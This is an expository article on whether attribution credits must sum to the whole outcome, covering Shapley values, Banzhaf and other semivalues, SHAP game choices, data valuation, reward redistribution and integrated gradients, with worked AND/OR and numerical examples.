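# Should credit always sum to the whole? Completeness rules in attribution, reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems

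## What it means for credit to sum to the whole

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing a result among the things that produced it. In machine learning, the result might be a model's prediction, which an analyst divides among the model's inputs, or *features*. It might also be the reward at the end of a game, which a training algorithm divides among the moves that led to it. Economists encountered the problem earlier, when dividing shared costs and joint profits. Many methods require the shares to add up to the result, measured from some starting point. Researchers who explain neural networks usually call this rule *completeness*.

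Measuring a part's credit in the obvious way, by removing it and seeing how far the result falls, can give credits that don't sum to the whole, even with only two parts. Suppose each part can be present or absent. In the AND case, the result is 1 if both parts are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either part takes the result from 1 to 0, so each earns a credit of 1 and the credits total 2. In the OR case, either part is enough for a result of 1. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so each earns 0 and the credits total 0. The result with both parts present is 1 in each case, so the rule requires the credits to total 1.

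Adding a single part to nothing reverses the pattern. In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) work through the OR case for an investment process with two features. They find that the credits sum to 2 when each feature is added on its own, and to 0 when each is left out in turn. Adding the parts in sequence always gives the right total, since each step starts where the previous one ended, but each part's credit then depends on the order.

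| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Result with neither part, one part, both parts | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Credit from removing one part at a time | 1 and 1 (total 2) | 0 and 0 (total 0) |
| Credit from adding one part to nothing | 0 and 0 (total 0) | 1 and 1 (total 2) |
| Credit from adding the parts in sequence | 0, then 1 (total 1) | 1, then 0 (total 1) |
| Equal split | ½ and ½ (total 1) | ½ and ½ (total 1) |

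The equal split, which is also the Shapley value from game theory here, adds up to the whole and treats the two parts alike. But it is the same for AND and OR, so someone who sees only "½ and ½" cannot tell whether losing one part would destroy the result or leave it unchanged.

OR-type redundancy occurs in real models. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes two internal representations in a network that play the same critical role when only one is necessary. Leave-one-out scores give both zero. The effect is weaker when the copies are imperfect. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, includes a synthetic test in which two of eight features were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target. The pair's leave-one-out scores added up to about half of what the forecast lost when both features were removed together.

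### The formula and what it leaves open

Write F for the quantity to explain, x for the actual input, x′ for the baseline and φ₁, …, φₙ for the shares of the n parts. Completeness is then the requirement

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, calls this equation "the closest the field has to a universal target". The equation fixes only the total, and someone must first choose the quantity, the baseline and the list of parts.

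Which part looks more important can depend on the quantity being divided. Moehle and colleagues give an example in which two features of an investment process raise the portfolio's risk from 0.1 to 2.3 and its turnover from 2 to 43. Their method assigns the first feature more of the increase in risk (1.25 against 0.95) but less of the increase in turnover (16.5 against 24.5).

A baseline is hard to avoid. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame a cause are already comparing what happened with a case where the cause was absent. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for object-recognition networks. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of baseline can matter, using the product x₁x₂, a numerical version of AND, with both inputs equal to 1. Whether the baseline is (0, 0) or (1, 0), the output rises by 1, and two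 standard methods assign credits that sum to 1, so both answers are complete. Measured from (0, 0), each input gets ½. Measured from (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed.

The baseline can also be an average. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) explain the expression "1 OR 1" by asking what a person would predict with both values hidden. Three of the four possible combinations give 1, so the starting point is ¾, the change to explain is ¼, and each value gets ⅛. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) work with brain scans and draw many baselines at random from their data, because activity in a resting brain is rarely flat at zero. They measure the total from the mean prediction over those baselines. Some definitions require completeness relative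 to one chosen baseline, and others, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes, require it at every baseline.

The shares also depend on which parts are listed. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that depends on one variable, with coefficient β and variance 1, in a dataset where all d variables are exact copies of each other. The variable's Shapley share is β²/d. If d is 100, the variable appears one hundredth as important as it would alone, even though its relation to the outcome is the same and the shares still sum to the whole.

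Game theorists call the rule *efficiency*, though it has nothing to do with speed or waste. Researchers who study cost sharing call it *budget balance*, and Moehle and colleagues call it *full attribution*. *Conservation* is a stricter version for neural networks, which compute in successive stages called *layers*. It requires the total credit to stay the same at every layer as a method passes credit back from the output to the input.

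"Completeness" also has meanings unrelated to sums. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, study circuits, the subsets of a model's internal connections that carry out a task. They call a circuit complete if it includes all the important paths, which they test by removing the circuit and checking that the model then fails at the task. OR is a problem here too, because if two parallel paths do the same job, either one reproduces the output, and a search for a small circuit will drop the other. Elsewhere, a complete ranking orders every pair of options, and a complete class of functions includes every function of interest.

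### Why people want the sum to hold

The plainest reason for credit to sum to the whole is that somebody has to pay the whole amount. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount it buys, times the unit price in foreign currency, times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department determines the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price, but neither controls the exchange rate. The firm wants to apportion blame or bonuses between the two departments.

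One natural method uses the *gradient*, the list of rates at which a function responds to small changes in each of its variables. It takes each rate at the final values and multiplies it by how far the variable moved:

- amount: 1 × 12 × 1.5 = 18
- price: 5 × 11 × 1.5 = 82.5
- exchange rate: 5 × 12 × 0.5 = 30

These add up to 130.5, but the total change is 86. The extra 44.5 is double counting. In a product, as in a logical AND, a rise in one factor adds more when the others are already high, and this method credits each factor as if the others had already risen. This is equivalent to removing one change at a time. Taking the rates at the starting values instead gives credits of 1, 44 and 2, which leaves 39 of the 86 unexplained.

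When the changes are introduced one at a time, the charges do sum to the total of 86. In the order amount, price, exchange rate, the charges are 1, 55 and 30. In the reverse order, the exchange rate is charged 2, the price 66 and the amount 18. The manufacturing department's bill is therefore 1 or 18, depending on the order. Completeness rules out the bill for 130.5, but it doesn't determine which order to use.

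Completeness also gives shares a common unit. Each share is an amount of the result, so its size and sign are meaningful. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes this point in favour of the rule. Shares can also be reported as percentages of the total. For example, in explaining a network's prediction that a molecule would be active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that a fixed total makes shares easier to compare between cases and between models.

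Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why importance should add up when variables interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a variable with ten times the share of another is really ten times as important. The leave-one-out score has a clear meaning without any sum, since it is the increase in prediction error when the variable is removed. Their objection seems right for questions about one variable at a time, although they acknowledge that the plain leave-one-out score has the OR problem, falling to zero for a variable with a perfect copy. The objection has less force when a fixed amount of money or reward has to be fully distributed.

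The rule is also useful as a check on arithmetic. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. Its shares sum exactly in theory, but a computer takes a finite number of steps, usually between 20 and 300. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise users to compare the sum of the shares with the actual difference in the output, and to use more steps if the two differ. This check can show that a calculation used too few steps, but not that it divided the credit badly, since an equal split over all the pixels of an image would also pass.

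### Explanations, training signals and additive functions

So far the shares have been explanations of a single outcome, computed afterwards without changing the model. The same rule can also constrain a training signal, and then the shares change what a system learns.

This happens mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) acts step by step and collects rewards. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, sometimes discounted so that later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then following the policy. The *advantage* is this Q-value minus the average Q-value over the actions the policy might have taken in that state, so it is already measured from a baseline.

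If the only reward comes at the end of a long episode, the agent gets little guidance about which steps earned it. *RUDDER* (2018) defines reward redistribution as a procedure that divides the return of each state-action sequence among its steps while preserving the total, or at least its expected value. The crudest version gives every step an equal share. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes this as an option when nothing is known about the task's structure.

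*ARCA* (2026) applies the rule to language models, which write their answers in tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer of T tokens receives a single advantage, which ARCA spreads across the tokens using non-negative weights that sum to 1. An even spread would give each token a weight of 1/T. ARCA fixes the sum to keep the overall size of the training update similar across weighting schemes, so that a difference in results reflects where the credit went.

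The rule can even restrict the form of a learned function. Sun and Sundararajan call a function additively separable if it is a sum of functions, one for each variable: f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Some methods for training teams of agents build the team's value this way, as a sum of the individual agents' values, so the agents' values add up to the team's value for every input.

Completeness is always attainable for a single outcome, because all the shares but one can be chosen freely and the last set to whatever remains. Requiring fixed shares to add up to the outcome for every combination of parts is a much stronger demand. In the AND case, each part alone gives 0, so both shares must be 0, but the two parts together give 1. In the OR case, each part alone gives 1, so both shares must be 1 and sum to 2, but the two parts together still give 1. An additive formula works for every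 combination only if there are no interactions, meaning effects that parts have only jointly.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. Both equal 3 at the input (1, 1, 1), and if the features are independent and average zero, both give each feature a Shapley share of 1. For the first function, the shares of any subset of features also add up to the expected output when only those features are known. This fails for the second function. When only x₂ is known, the expected output is 0, but the share of x₂ is 1.

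The remedy is to give interactions their own terms. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, note that every function can be written as a sum of terms if those terms can involve groups of any size, though the same function may then have several such formulas. With 0 for an absent part and 1 for a present one, AND is x₁x₂, and OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The coefficient of the joint term x₁x₂ is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method divides each joint term equally among the parts involved, so each part gets 0 + ½ under AND and 1 − ½ under OR. Both equal ½, so the credits no longer show the sign that distinguished the two cases.

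## Shapley values and the efficiency axiom

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share the gains of cooperation that generalises the equal split in the AND and OR examples. It starts from a *coalition game*, which consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns each subset of players, or coalition, the value it achieves without the others. The players can be firms, input features or training examples. The empty coalition usually has value zero, but if it doesn't, its value serves as the baseline.

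A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when player i joins. The Shapley value of player i is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions S that lack i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight is the fraction of the n! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average, over all orders, of what that player adds on arrival. The contributions in each order sum to the full value, so the averages do too.

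### Four axioms and one formula

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, list the four axioms that single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to v(N), the value of all the players together.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition without them get equal shares.
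- **Additivity:** when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

The proof of uniqueness breaks a game into joint effects, one for each subset of players. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, define the joint effect of a subset T, also called its Harsanyi dividend, as its value minus the joint effects of all the smaller subsets inside it:

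λ(T) = v(T) − Σ λ(R), summed over all R strictly inside T.

The value of any coalition is then the sum of the joint effects of the subsets it contains.

Now take a game with only one joint effect, so that a coalition is worth λ(T) if it includes all of T and zero otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares sum to λ(T), so each member of T must get λ(T)/|T|. Every game is a sum of such simple games, and additivity therefore fixes the shares in all of them:

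φᵢ = Σ λ(T)/|T|, summed over all T that include i.

Dividing joint effects equally in this way is what gave each part ½ under both AND and OR.

If any one of the other Shapley axioms is dropped, other rules can also satisfy efficiency. Without symmetry, a rule could credit each player with its marginal contribution in one fixed order of arrival. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, apply such an order to the product x₁x₂x₃ with every input equal to 1, and the last variable gets all the credit. Without the null-player axiom, every player could get v(N)/n. Without additivity, a rule could split the total equally among all players except the null ones. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that this rule would give the same score to every feature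 that affects a linear model's output, whatever its coefficient.

### What remains without efficiency

Dropping efficiency and keeping the other three axioms leaves a family of rules called *semivalues*. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) restates a 1981 theorem that every semivalue is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The theorem uses a slightly stronger null-player axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount c to every coalition gets c. Every semivalue is therefore complete when players don't affect one another's contributions, so the totals can differ only when players interact.

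Leave-one-out is a semivalue that puts all its weight on the coalition of everyone else. The *Banzhaf index* weights all coalitions equally:

Bᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S without i.

In a game whose value can only rise from 0 to 1, this is the probability that player i makes the difference when a coin toss decides whether each other player takes part. With two players, it equals the Shapley value. Three players are enough to separate them:

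| A coalition is worth 1 if it has | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three players | 1 each (total 3) | ¼ each (total ¾) | ⅓ each (total 1) |
| at least two players | 0 each (total 0) | ½ each (total 3/2) | ⅓ each (total 1) |
| at least one player | 0 each (total 0) | ¼ each (total ¾) | ⅓ each (total 1) |

When all three players are needed, a player makes a difference only if both others are present, which is one of the four possible coalitions of the other two. When any two suffice, a player makes a difference only if exactly one other is present, which is two of the four. The Banzhaf index therefore gives each player ¼ in the first game and ½ in the second, while the Shapley value gives the same score in both. But the Banzhaf index also gives ¼ when any one player is enough, so dropping the requirement that scores sum to the total doesn't guarantee that they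 reveal how the players interact.

Kwon and Zou (2021) prove in *Beta Shapley* that two semivalues with the same total in every game must be the same rule. Specifying the total for every game therefore determines a semivalue's weights.

### How SHAP turns a prediction into a game

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. The features are the players. The value of a coalition S is the model's expected output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are unknown. This is the average prediction when no features are known and the actual prediction when all are known, so the scores sum to the actual prediction minus the average.

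Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide what replaces them. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several choices. One takes the missing values from a fixed baseline input. Another, usually called the *interventional* version, draws them from the data without regard to the known features. The *conditional* version draws them only from cases that match the known features.

Choosing between the interventional and conditional versions can change the scores greatly without changing their sum. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes y² and does not use a second feature, x. Nearly all the data have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. The output for that case is 25 and the average is about 2.5, which leaves about 22.5 to explain. The interventional version assigns all of it to y. In the conditional version,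 knowing that x is 5 identifies the rare case and therefore the value of y, so each feature gets about 11.25 even though the model never uses x.

Both answers satisfy all four axioms, since x is not a null player in the conditional game. They disagree because they come from different games. The same disagreement appeared when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. The model did not use seven of its ten features, yet the conditional version gave those seven non-zero scores.

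Kumar and colleagues note that crediting an unused feature can help expose a proxy, as when a model uses a person's neighbourhood in place of their race. The interventional version has its own weakness, because it can combine values that never occur together. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates an impossible input, and the model's behaviour on that input affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on artificial ones, so that the models' explanations looked fair.

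Even the total can depend on how the missing values are drawn. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product of two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The product averages 0.5 in the data, but 0.25 if each feature is drawn separately. When both features are 1, the scores sum to 1 minus the average, which is 0.5 using the data and 0.75 using separate draws.

### Misleading scores and their causes

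The Banzhaf index drops efficiency but keeps the other Shapley axioms, so it can be used as a rough check on whether efficiency causes a bad result. If the problem remains under Banzhaf, dropping efficiency is not enough to fix it.

Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, and list an exact copy of B as a third feature, C. This changes A's share of the credit even though the model's predictions stay the same. If the prediction is the AND of A and B, their formulas raise A's share from ½ to ⅔ and give B and C ⅙ each. For OR, A's share falls from ½ to ⅓. An audit of a sensitive feature could therefore depend on whether the auditor also lists a perfectly correlated one. The Banzhaf index moves A's score in the same directions, to ¾ for AND and ¼ for OR. Both measures shift because adding C changes the list of players, which is part of the game.

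In another of their examples, the model multiplies independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the whole prediction is one joint effect and every feature gets an equal share. With inputs of 100 and 0.1, the output is 10 and each input gets 5. These scores reasonably explain why the output differs from the average, since replacing either input with its mean would remove the whole difference. Using them to decide which input to change is a mistake, because adding 1 to the small input raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the large one raises it by only 0.1.

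The same misuse is possible with one feature. Kumar and colleagues take the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The output at x = 1 is 2 and the average output is 0, so every semivalue gives x a score of 2. The function is already at its maximum there, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that a higher x would raise the output further. A later theorem generalizes a related warning to methods that are both complete and linear.

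People read too much into SHAP scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what the scores represented but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

#### Choosing features

Fryer and colleagues examine the use of Shapley values for feature selection, where an analyst keeps the highest-scoring features and discards the rest. In one of their games, three passengers share a taxi. A ride is worth 10 if the third passenger is in it, otherwise 7 if the second is, and otherwise 3 if the first is. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, although a ride with only the third passenger is worth the full 10.

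In another game, player 1 is worth 0 alone but raises any team it joins to the maximum of 10. Players 2 and 3 are worth 7 each alone and 7 together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4 for players 1, 2 and 3. Keeping the two players with the highest Shapley values gives a team worth 7, while player 1 with either of the others would give 10. The Banzhaf values are 2.25, 4.25 and 4.25, so ranking by them selects the same pair.

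Efficiency is part of the problem because it rules out leave-one-out, which gives the right answer in both games (0, 0 and 3 for the taxi; 3, 0 and 0 for the team). But leave-one-out has the OR problem, so an analyst who relied on it could discard both of two identical features. The deeper problem is using Shapley values for selection, since selection concerns the best subset and Shapley values average over many others.

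Fryer and colleagues also show how much the choice of game matters. They simulate an outcome equal to the sum of three features plus noise, and a fourth feature equal to the same sum plus separate noise. Once the three are known, the fourth adds nothing to a prediction of the outcome. When the game is the share of variance that a linear model explains, the fourth feature gets 0.26 and the others get 0.16 each. SHAP scores from a tree-based model trained on a million simulated cases also rank the fourth feature first. SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to the reduction in a model's prediction error, gives the fourth feature 1 and the others 4 each. Each of these methods divides a different total. SAGE did less well in a simulated version of the game with the worthless but decisive player, whom it ranked last.

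One of their objections is directly about efficiency. Some measures of model quality penalise extra features, so the full set of features can be worth less than one of its subsets. The Shapley values still sum to the value of the full set, even though that subset would be a better choice.

#### Irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva reported classifiers whose exact SHAP scores rank features in what they consider the wrong order. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a small example with two binary inputs. The model returns 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it returns −½ if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. At (1, 1), the output changes only if the first input changes, but the first input's SHAP score is 0 and the second's is ¼.

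The first input's score is zero because the Shapley value averages two effects that cancel. Learning that the first input is 1 raises the expected output by ¼, from the overall average of ¾ to 1, if the second is unknown. It lowers the expected output by ¼, from 5/4 to 1, if the second is already known to be 1. With two players the Banzhaf index gives the same scores, so the efficiency axiom does not cause the zero.

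Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the game rather than the Shapley value, so they change only the game. In their version, a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees that the output stays the same (or within a chosen tolerance), and 0 otherwise. If no change is tolerated, the first input now gets 1 and the second gets 0. They prove that a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, meaning it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. The new scores are still complete, but they sum to 1 instead of the gap between the prediction and the average.

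The repaired scores have this guarantee, but they are NP-hard to compute for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tested a change to the SHAP software that needs less computation. It replaces the model's output with a yes-or-no answer to whether the prediction stays the same. They ran it on six decision trees from the earlier papers, with 112 inputs in all. The original software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. The test shows that the change fixes known cases, but it gives little evidence of how common the problem is in larger models, and the modified version lacks the theoretical guarantee.

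The original scores correctly measure average changes in the expected output, but they mislead a user who takes a zero to mean that a feature had no influence on the prediction.

### Valuing training data without a fixed total

Researchers have tested dropping the efficiency axiom most directly in *data valuation*, which scores training examples by their usefulness. Each example is a player, and a coalition's value is typically the accuracy of a model trained on it. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the Shapley value to this game.

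Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in data valuation. Finding bad examples requires only a ranking, which stays the same if every score is multiplied by the same positive number. Efficiency also makes Data Shapley give every coalition size the same total weight, which is a disadvantage if some sizes are more informative than others. Adding one example to a large training set barely changes the model, so noise easily hides the effect. In trials with 200 examples, the contributions of clean and mislabelled examples overlapped once the coalitions had more than about 150 members.

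Their alternative, Beta Shapley, has two parameters that set the weights. Beta(1, 1) is Data Shapley, Beta(16, 1) favours small coalitions, and Beta(1, 16) favours large ones. Kwon and Zou tested the rules on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression. In one experiment, they flipped 10% of the training labels and tried to find the flipped ones, measuring success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. In another experiment, they trained on a quarter of the data, favouring examples to which the rule gave high values.

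| Rule | Complete | Finding wrong labels (mean F1) | Training on a quarter of the data (mean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | no | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4, 1) | no | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | yes | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | no | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | no | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | – | 0.722 |

Data Shapley, which satisfies efficiency, performed between the alternatives that drop it. Dropping efficiency allows other weights, and the results depended on which were chosen. Weights favouring small coalitions did better than Data Shapley, while weights favouring large ones did much worse. The benefit also depended on the task. When Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-scoring examples one by one from the full dataset, Data Shapley did slightly better than the others.

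Wang and Jia also point out that training a neural network involves randomness, so the same coalition can give a different accuracy each time. They scored 20 images in five runs that differed only in this randomness and compared the rankings. The average agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for the Banzhaf index.

Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf index has the largest *safety margin* of any semivalue. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the coalition values that could reverse the ranking of two clearly distinguishable examples. Intuitively, a disturbance does the most damage where a rule puts the most weight, and the Banzhaf index weights all coalitions equally, so no coalition is especially vulnerable. Estimating the index also takes little computation. One trains models on random subsets of the data and scores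 each example by the average accuracy of the models trained with it minus the average accuracy of those trained without it. Every trained model helps to score every example, and Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue allows this.

The practical results are less one-sided. Wang and Jia trained neural networks on 13 datasets, sampling higher-scoring examples more often. The Banzhaf version had the best or joint-best accuracy on 11 of them. For finding mislabelled examples, it beat Data Shapley on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on four. Some of those losses were large, such as 0.36 against 0.57 on one dataset, and Data Shapley had a slightly higher mean F1 score over all 13 (0.35 against 0.33). Beta Shapley was included in only nine of the comparisons because its weights become numerically unstable with 1,000 or more examples. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors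 Classification* (2026) continues work on this approach for classifiers that label a case by its closest neighbours.

These papers' argument against efficiency concerns ranking and doesn't extend to dividing a fixed payment among the people who supplied the data.

### Ignoring negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, make a case against efficiency for explaining predictions. They define the interaction between players i and j, given a coalition T, as

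v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The interaction between two players is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. A player's Shapley value equals what it achieves alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions, so redundancy lowers its share.

Chang and colleagues give the example max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈), where each input is 1 if that player is present and 0 if not. Player 8 can contribute 7 and player 4 only 4, but player 8 has the lower Shapley value, 2.5 against 3.25, because players 5, 6 and 7 can each contribute 6 without it. They propose setting negative interactions to zero, which gives player 8 a value of 7 and player 4 a value of 4.

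All the interactions in this example are negative or zero, so the new rule gives each player a score equal to what it would achieve alone. The eight scores sum to 32, while the function's value is 11, so they no longer divide the output.

Efficiency alone doesn't force the order that Chang and colleagues object to. Giving each maximum entirely to the player who attains it would also award 7 and 4, which correctly sum to 11, though that rule isn't additive. Dropping efficiency alone doesn't fix the order either, since the Banzhaf index gives player 8 only 1.75 and player 4 about 3.13. The new rule changes the order because it ignores redundancy.

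The tests used image classifiers and a model that classifies film reviews. In one negative review, the approximate Shapley value highlighted only "hardly be", while the new rule highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". Chang and colleagues report that their explanations were more concentrated, with 30% lower complexity on average. They acknowledge that an approximate version of SHAP sometimes did better on their numerical tests, in which they add the highest-scoring parts of an image or remove the lowest-scoring ones. They advise more care with negative interactions when a fall in the output is itself meaningful, as when a model predicts a quantity.

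### Keeping the total and showing the interactions

An analyst could show interactions and still preserve the total by reporting the joint effects from the uniqueness proof, which sum to v(N). The pair's own score would then differ between AND and OR.

Scoring every group of features is difficult because ten features form 1,023 groups and 20 form more than a million. Interaction indices therefore usually score only small groups, often pairs, and complete versions must assign the effects of larger groups to the groups they score. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, for example, sets a maximum group size and divides each larger group's effect equally among the groups of that size within it.

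This can bring the original problem back. When all three players are needed, the only joint effect is +1 for the trio, and an index limited to pairs splits it equally, giving each pair ⅓. When any two players suffice, each pair has an effect of +1 and the trio has −2, so each pair gets 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. The two games again have identical scores. The index does distinguish them from the game where one player is enough, in which each player gets 1 and each pair gets −⅔.

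*Shapley Residuals*, the 2021 paper that compared x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃, instead keeps the Shapley values and adds a measure of how much information each one leaves out. For a given player, the method lists every step in which someone joins a coalition, recording the given player's marginal contribution when that player joins and zero when someone else does. It then finds the game whose changes in value across these steps best fit the list by least squares. The value of all players together in that game is the given player's Shapley value, and the remaining mismatch is the residual. The residual is zero if the player's contribution is the same whoever else is present.

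For AND and OR, each player's residual consists of four numbers, each +¼ or −¼, and the signs for AND are the reverse of those for OR. The residual's overall size is ½ in both cases. The size therefore shows that the Shapley value of ½ leaves something out, but only the full residual distinguishes a necessary part (AND) from a redundant one (OR).

### A different set of axioms

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, which is another reason to look for alternatives. Hiraki and colleagues propose a rule, ESENSC, that needs only 2n + 2 values and whose credits still sum to the total. For 20 features, that is 42 values instead of 1,048,576.

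The rule averages what each player adds to the empty coalition and what the full coalition loses without that player. These averages need not sum to the whole, so it divides the difference equally among the *active* players, those for whom at least one of the two numbers is not zero. Hiraki and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction, measured by squared changes, that restores the sum while leaving inactive players at zero. With four or more players, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

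- **Efficiency**, as before.
- **Null player**, as before.
- **Restricted differential marginality:** if the difference between two players' contributions to every coalition is the same in two games, the difference between their shares is the same too. This applies only when both players are active and the two games have the same active players.
- **Pairwise interaction splitting:** if no joint effect involves more than two players, each player gets its own effect plus half of every pair effect it belongs to.
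- **Information parsimony:** the shares depend on the values of at most 2n + 2 coalitions.

The Shapley value satisfies the first four axioms but not the last. Two complete rules can therefore each be the only one that satisfies a plausible list of axioms, so how strongly a uniqueness theorem supports a rule depends on how well its axioms are justified.

Hiraki and colleagues also tried a complete rule that divides the total in proportion to what each player achieves alone. If the players achieve −3 and 2 alone and 1 together, the rule gives them 3 and −2, which sum to 1 but have the wrong signs. On house-price data, rules of this kind were unstable. ESENSC stayed close to exact SHAP scores in tests with up to 16 features, often closer than widely used approximations. It can therefore substitute for SHAP and needs less computation, but like SHAP it depends on how the game treats missing features.

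Because ESENSC uses few coalitions, it can fail in games where interactions appear only in coalitions of intermediate size. Suppose any two of three players are enough to produce the total value of 1. No player produces anything alone, and removing any one player from the full coalition loses nothing. That leaves no active players to share the total, so ESENSC is undefined.

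## Integrated gradients and completeness

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most image models. They average over every order in which the pixels can be added, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, usually needs a few hundred runs at most, because one gradient computation covers all the pixels.

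A gradient taken at a single point can give the wrong total when the function is curved, as in the earlier example of the firm that buys abroad. Integrated gradients moves the amount, the price and the exchange rate together from their old values to their new ones and averages the gradients along the way. It attributes about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to the full 86 rise in spending.

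A function can also level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is 0, so a score based on it would also be 0, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1.

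### The formula and its total

The credit of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral is the average gradient along that line.

Completeness follows from two facts of calculus. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

dF/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

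By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the credits. The argument still holds if the function has a few kinks, but the gradient must exist almost everywhere on the line. For example, max(x₁, x₂), a numerical version of OR, has no gradient where x₁ = x₂. That includes every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined there.

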